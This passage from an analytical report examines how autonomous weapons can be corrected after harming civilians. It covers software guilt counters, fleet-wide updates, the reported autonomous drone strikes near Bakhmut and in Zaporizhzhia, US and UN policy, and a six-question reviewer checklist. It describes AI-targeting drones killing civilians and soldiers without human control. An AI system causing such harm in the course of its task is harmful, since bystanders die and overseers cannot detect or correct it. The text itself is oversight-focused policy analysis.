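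The adaptor lacked this advantage because each robot kept its own guilt value. If 500 robots had the same faulty forecast and each had to make two bad attacks before losing all its weapons, the fleet could make 1,000 bad attacks before it was fully disarmed. A shared guilt value would have stopped the robots much sooner.

But an error in shared software also reaches every copy. Suppose that 500 weapons make a total of 1,000 attacks a week and that 1 per cent, or ten, hit civilians by mistake (these numbers are invented too). Human crews with the same error rate would make as many wrong attacks, but their mistakes would vary, and some crews would recognise what others had missed and might warn them. The weapons would all mistake the same kind of tractor for a target, and if they moved to farming country at harvest time, the whole fleet's error rate could rise at once. Even at ten a week, there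 would be 60 wrong attacks if investigators took four weeks to find the cause and the fix took another two, and 520 in a year if nobody found it.

Updates can also introduce new errors. A force can guard against this by sending an update to a few weapons first, but in wartime people may die because of the delay. Suppose a force has 500 weapons, which together make ten wrong attacks a week. A good update would eliminate these attacks, while a bad one would triple them to 30 a week. The force can update all 500 weapons immediately, or try the update on 25 for two weeks.

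| | Wrong attacks in two weeks if the update is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Release to all 500 weapons | 0 | 60 |
| Trial on 25 weapons | 19 | 22 |

The trial causes 19 extra wrong attacks if the update is good and prevents 38 if it is bad. On these figures, it is worth running only if the chance of a bad update is more than one in three. The force could mostly avoid this trade-off by suspending the affected type of attack until testers have finished, if it can accept the military disadvantage.

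A trial in combat may also fail to reveal the problem. The 25 weapons would make about 100 attacks in the two weeks. A bad update would cause about three wrong attacks, compared with an expected one under the old software. Investigators who miss most of the deaths indoors might not find any of these wrong attacks. Tests on recorded images of known objects are safer and can cover thousands of cases, but the images need to resemble the places where the weapon will fight.

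Being able to correct every weapon with one fix is therefore a strong argument for autonomous weapons only where people reliably find the harm. One investigation can then protect people across a whole campaign, but if the harm goes unnoticed, the weapons will repeat the mistake more consistently than human crews would. Using several different models would make it less likely that all the weapons fail together, but each model would need its own tests and corrections, and a fix would no longer reach every weapon.

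### Can a number replace remorse?

In *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, LaGrandeur (2015) objects that software guilt begins only after an atrocity. That is true of human guilt too. The governor was meant to prevent the first mistake, and a force can also learn from near misses, such as an attack that an operator stopped when a bus appeared. LaGrandeur adds that few battlefield situations are identical, and asks how many atrocities a robot would have to commit before it could avoid the next one. This is a good objection to a robot that learns only from its own mistakes, but it has less force against a fleet that pools its cases. It also has less force against the adaptor's cruder method of taking weapons away from the robot, which prevents their use in any situation.

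The objection about harm that the sensors miss is harder to answer. A guilt value based on aerial video would often stay near zero, because the video doesn't show people indoors. Arkin and colleagues let people on the ground report deaths to the robot, but the adaptor counted guilt over a single mission, which might last hours. Families and journalists often need weeks or years to establish who died. A modern version would have to accept reports long after the mission and apply them to every weapon with the same software.

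The last objection is that a number is not remorse. Arkin and colleagues agree that their robot feels nothing. They wanted the useful effect of guilt, which is that people who condemn something they did may act differently next time. A weapon that stops protects civilians in a later attack better than a pilot who grieves and fires again. The electric-shock experiments showed that feeling responsible does not guarantee restraint. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* makes the related legal point that the law of war does not require a weapon to have intentions. LaGrandeur warns that a machine that could really feel guilt might suffer.

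Behaviour is the right test for the weapon, but remorse affects more than a person's next decision to fire. People who regret a death sometimes look for facts that nobody asked them to find, tell a superior that the rules are wrong, or apologise to the family. The adaptor responds only to what its designers set it to count. An officer might be troubled by 20 deaths that everyone had forecast and approved, and ask whether the limit should have been 20. The adaptor would add nothing to its total for those deaths, so a person still has to be responsible for asking that question.

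## Testing whether an autonomous weapon can be corrected

Two attacks in Ukraine give an early idea of what happens after an autonomous weapon kills someone. In both, drones reportedly selected targets with no link to an operator. The first killed soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and the second killed civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Bakhmut attack became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described it to New Scientist at an embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The drones had no video feed or other communication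 link, and Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

The account comes from a manufacturer with an interest in showing that such drones work. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats the account as unconfirmed.

If the account is accurate, the people who launched the drones chose an area and the software attacked whatever it found there. They could protect civilians only by making sure beforehand that none were present. That may be possible on a stretch of front that residents left long ago, but it doesn't protect a soldier who is trying to surrender. The drones also sent back no pictures, so the force needed another way to find out whom the drones had killed.

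### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone called a Molniya flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall nearby and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that no human pilot had guided the drone. Operators had programmed it to fly to the station and then pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise.

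Kramer relies on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and a forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the US chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of target the drone would attack.

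Some of these findings are stronger than others. The missing antennas and the radio silence make a remote pilot unlikely, but both would also be expected of a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The terrain images could have been used only for navigation. The best evidence that the drone selected its own target is therefore the code, which only Ukrainian officials and their experts have described. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were genuine, but those photographs show two other drones that had not exploded. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. The claim that Russia used such drones in Zaporizhzhia is well supported, but the claim that this drone was one of them depends more on trusting the Ukrainian investigators.

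It is unknown whether anything changed on the Russian side. Neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions a Russian inquiry, admission or change to the drones.

Ukraine is testing weapons that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza says that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because few independent reporters can work there.

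### What the rules require after an attack

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the US Department of Defense's summary, the weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", they must have performed well in tests under realistic conditions, and those who use them must do so with care and within the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. A Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

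None of those requirements covers what to do after civilians die. US commands get that guidance mainly from the 2023 instruction on civilian harm, but the Trump administration has cut most of the staff who carried it out.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards. Tan was still calling for an update in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one since. A yearly review could help with correction if reviewers had to study the past year's civilian deaths, but the memorandum's stated purpose is to keep up with new capabilities.

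Allied policies also focus on human control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles state that "clear human responsibility shall apply", which at least implies that someone must answer for an attack afterwards.

The international talks have taken place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose group of governmental experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements for a possible agreement and describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this could cover a sensor or a piece of software merely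 because it can contribute to an attack. A broad definition would help investigators, since the cause of a strike may lie far from the weapon, as the wrong database entry did at Minab, but it leaves states unsure which components they have to review.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, finds a gap in the experts' report. The report covers human control before and during use, but once a drone has lost its link, only the choices people made before launch can count towards their liability. The report also gives no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

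The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that, after talks ran overnight into 21 November, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to both US and Russian opposition. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After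 Russian Objections* (2026) reports that the Guardian's account emphasises Russia's objections.

The conference therefore created no new duty to investigate or correct anything. The future instrument could still include one, such as a duty to keep each weapon's targeting records and check a sample of its attacks.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites the call by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urged states to return to a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

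### A ban, or limits on use?

The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on how quickly a person's status can change. A fighter who drops a rifle and raises both hands may no longer be a lawful target a second later, and a girl cutting grass may look like a man burying a bomb. These problems are smaller for weapons that target objects such as missile launchers, which can't surrender and look much the same all day. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict a commander whose weapon killed in a way nobody foresaw.

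A ban also has the practical advantage of protecting the first victim, if states obey it. Correction starts only after someone has died and someone else has noticed. This advantage matters most for weapons with no link, because their owners are the least likely to notice a death.

Supporters of regulated use compare these weapons with the ones they might replace. Kramer reports that some experts want to require AI in future weapons, because an ordinary artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This argument is strong when the alternative is a shell, but much weaker when it is a drone pilot who could see a young woman running and turn the drone away. Armies have a strong reason to keep developing autonomous drones, since drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets and these drones do not need pilots. Armies may accept limits on the area, duration and type of target more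 readily than a ban.

Some argue that commanders are already legally liable for what their weapons do. Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers this unrealistic when a drone has flown out of contact behind enemy lines, because nobody can verify what it detected. Investigators could at least read from the code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage which targets the drone was looking for. But the code does not show what the camera captured in the last seconds, and the next version may be encrypted.

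Encryption would also make a ban harder to enforce. The same small computer can detect propane tanks or people, depending on its software, so an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone complies.

The proposed ban would have covered the drones near Bakhmut, which attacked everyone they found, but probably not the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was looking for tanks of gas and killed people by accident. Existing law already forbids attacks on a petrol station unless it is a military objective, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that this one was.

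The case for a ban on targeting people is therefore strongest for weapons without a communications link. Even under such a ban, autonomous weapons would still need correction, because those aimed at objects also kill bystanders. States that prefer regulated use should show that they can find bystander deaths and act on them.

### Six questions for a reviewer

The questions below are for a reviewer, such as a military inspector, a parliamentary committee or an outside expert with access to the records. They follow the six steps of correction and apply to a weapon together with the force that uses it, because the same drone may be easy to correct in one army and impossible in another. If the weapon is already in use, the reviewer should ask for evidence from real attacks, because a written procedure shows only what the force intended.

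| Step | Question | Evidence for a pass | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Would the force find out about civilian harm if no outsider reported it? | Staff check a random sample of attacks with a source other than the weapon's own sensors | Staff record "no civilian harm" for attacks that nobody checked |
| Explain | Can investigators work out why the weapon hit what it hit? | They recover its settings, software version and last images, and can reproduce the error | The finding is "malfunction", or the only records were on the weapon |
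| Answer | Does a named person have to explain the attack to somebody who can order changes? | The person who set the target type or area has done so in an earlier case | Only the operator has to explain, or nobody does |
| Change | Has somebody changed a rule or setting that addresses the cause? | A dated order or software change matches the findings | The force apologises or promises a review but keeps the same settings |
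| Carry | Has the change reached every person and weapon that needs it? | Randomly chosen weapons, including those in distant depots, have the new version | Some units still launch weapons with the old one |
| Check | Did harm per attack fall afterwards? | Staff inspected attacks in the same way before and after the change | The force cites only a lower total, or the absence of complaints |

A reviewer should record each answer as a pass, a failure or unknown, and not average them, because a force that never notices harm cannot correct it, however well it does on the other questions. An unknown has to count against the weapon in a decision about whether to allow its use, since the force is the party that could supply the missing evidence, but it has to stay unknown in an investigation of a past attack.

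Most of the test can take place before a war. A force could stage ten incidents on a firing range, with dummies for civilians and a different hidden fault in each, and see how many its investigators find, explain and correct. Even ten successes would leave some doubt. A force that really succeeds only 74 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that well:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

A range also has no jamming, no collapsed houses and no enemy on the ground, so real results would probably be worse.

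Answering the last question requires far more data. Suppose that 5 per cent of a weapon's attacks harm civilians and that a correction cuts this to 2.5 per cent (both figures are invented). By the usual statistical standard, a reviewer who wanted a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement would have to inspect about 900 attacks from before the correction and 900 from after it. A new weapon has no such combat record, so the reviewer has to rely on tests with recorded images until it does.

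### Four arrangements compared

The next table applies the questions to four ways of carrying out an attack. The first three rows draw on the record of US and allied forces, mostly in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Iran. The answers are judgements about what each method makes possible, and a careless force could fail every question whichever method it used.

| Arrangement | Notice | Explain | Answer | Change | Carry | Check |
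|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops on the ground | Likely, if they can visit the site and talk to survivors | Likely, since soldiers and witnesses can describe what happened | Possible, through the chain of command | Yes, as with the tactical directives in Afghanistan | Slow, because each unit needs training and then leaves | Possible, as the fall in deaths from air attacks showed |
| Remote drone crew | Partly, since video misses people indoors | Partly, from the video and the crew's account | Possible, but nobody faced discipline after the Kabul strike | Yes, the Pentagon promised new procedures after Kabul | Weak, since similar faults kept recurring | Mostly unknown, and the figures from Pakistan are inconclusive |
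| Person approving software's targets | Partly, if somebody checks the site separately | Partly, if the approver could see the evidence behind the proposal | Possible, but the approver may have spent only seconds on the case | Yes, as with the changes to Maven after Minab | Fast within one system, but other databases may stay wrong | Unknown, because outsiders cannot tell which strikes used the software |
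| Unlinked autonomous weapon | Unlikely without a separate observer | Unlikely unless records or wreckage survive | Possible, if the force names someone before launch | Possible, by changing the settings or withdrawing the weapon | Possible for weapons still in store, impossible for those in flight | Unknown |

An autonomous weapon could combine the thoroughness of troops with the speed of shared software if it sent home a record of each decision before impact and a second drone or a ground team checked its attacks. But an enemy can detect and jam a radio link, so the forces with the strongest reason to use such weapons also have the strongest reason to leave the link out.

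### Working through the Zaporizhzhia strike

The first question is whether the Russian force could have found out about the three deaths without the people in Zaporizhzhia, who knew at once. The drone had no way to report, and none of the others in its group was transmitting. Russia may have had another source, such as a reconnaissance drone high above the city, but no published account mentions one. The weapon therefore fails the first question, but whether the force would fail it is unknown. By 24 August at the latest, anyone in Moscow could have read about the deaths in the press.

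Ukrainian investigators know which station the drone was flying to, what it would probably have attacked there and that it failed to get past a building. They either do not know or have not published whether its software detected the people nearby. Russian engineers lack the wreckage, but they have the design and could try to reproduce the crash in a simulator. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the drone had been "trained in virtual reality". It is not known whether the engineers have tried this, so the best explanation so far comes from the Ukrainian investigators, who cannot change the weapon.

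That explanation also shows how a correction could make things worse. The immediate fault was in the drone's flying. If engineers only improved its ability to avoid walls, the next one would reach the propane tanks of a working petrol station in a city, and might kill more people. Raising the software's confidence threshold for attacking would not help either, because its makers trained it to find those tanks. To protect civilians, the people who decide where to send the drones would have to stop sending them to petrol stations. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps, as well as at military recruitment centres. If they are right, Russia chose the target deliberately, and better information would not change that choice.

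Nobody on the Russian side has publicly answered for the attack. The accounts do not name the unit, the commander who chose the station or the engineers who trained the software. In response to questions, Nvidia said that it does not sell the computer in Russia, that resellers offer it widely and that it cannot track each device. The company had no part in choosing the target, so its answer does not meet the test. It is unknown whether a Russian officer had to explain the strike in private.

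It is also unknown whether anyone in Russia changed the drones or their targets, but outsiders could find out without Russian help. According to the Ukrainian officials, Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and some of them land intact. Investigators could date each computer they recover and compare the lists of targets in the code. If propane tanks disappeared from the lists in every recovered drone launched after a certain week, that would be good evidence that somebody had changed the rule across the whole fleet. If tanks remained on some lists but not others, either the change had not reached every unit or different units had different orders. Encryption would prevent this check, but Ukraine could still record which places the drones fly towards.

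Answering the final question requires knowing how many of these drones Russia launched before and after July, and how many of them harmed civilians. Neither side has published those numbers, and without them a month with no deaths would be weak evidence of a correction. The evidence so far shows that the strike was a clear failure, that the weapon could not report what it had done, and that the other side, but not Russia, is known to have an explanation. Whether Russia has taken any of the steps that should follow is unknown.
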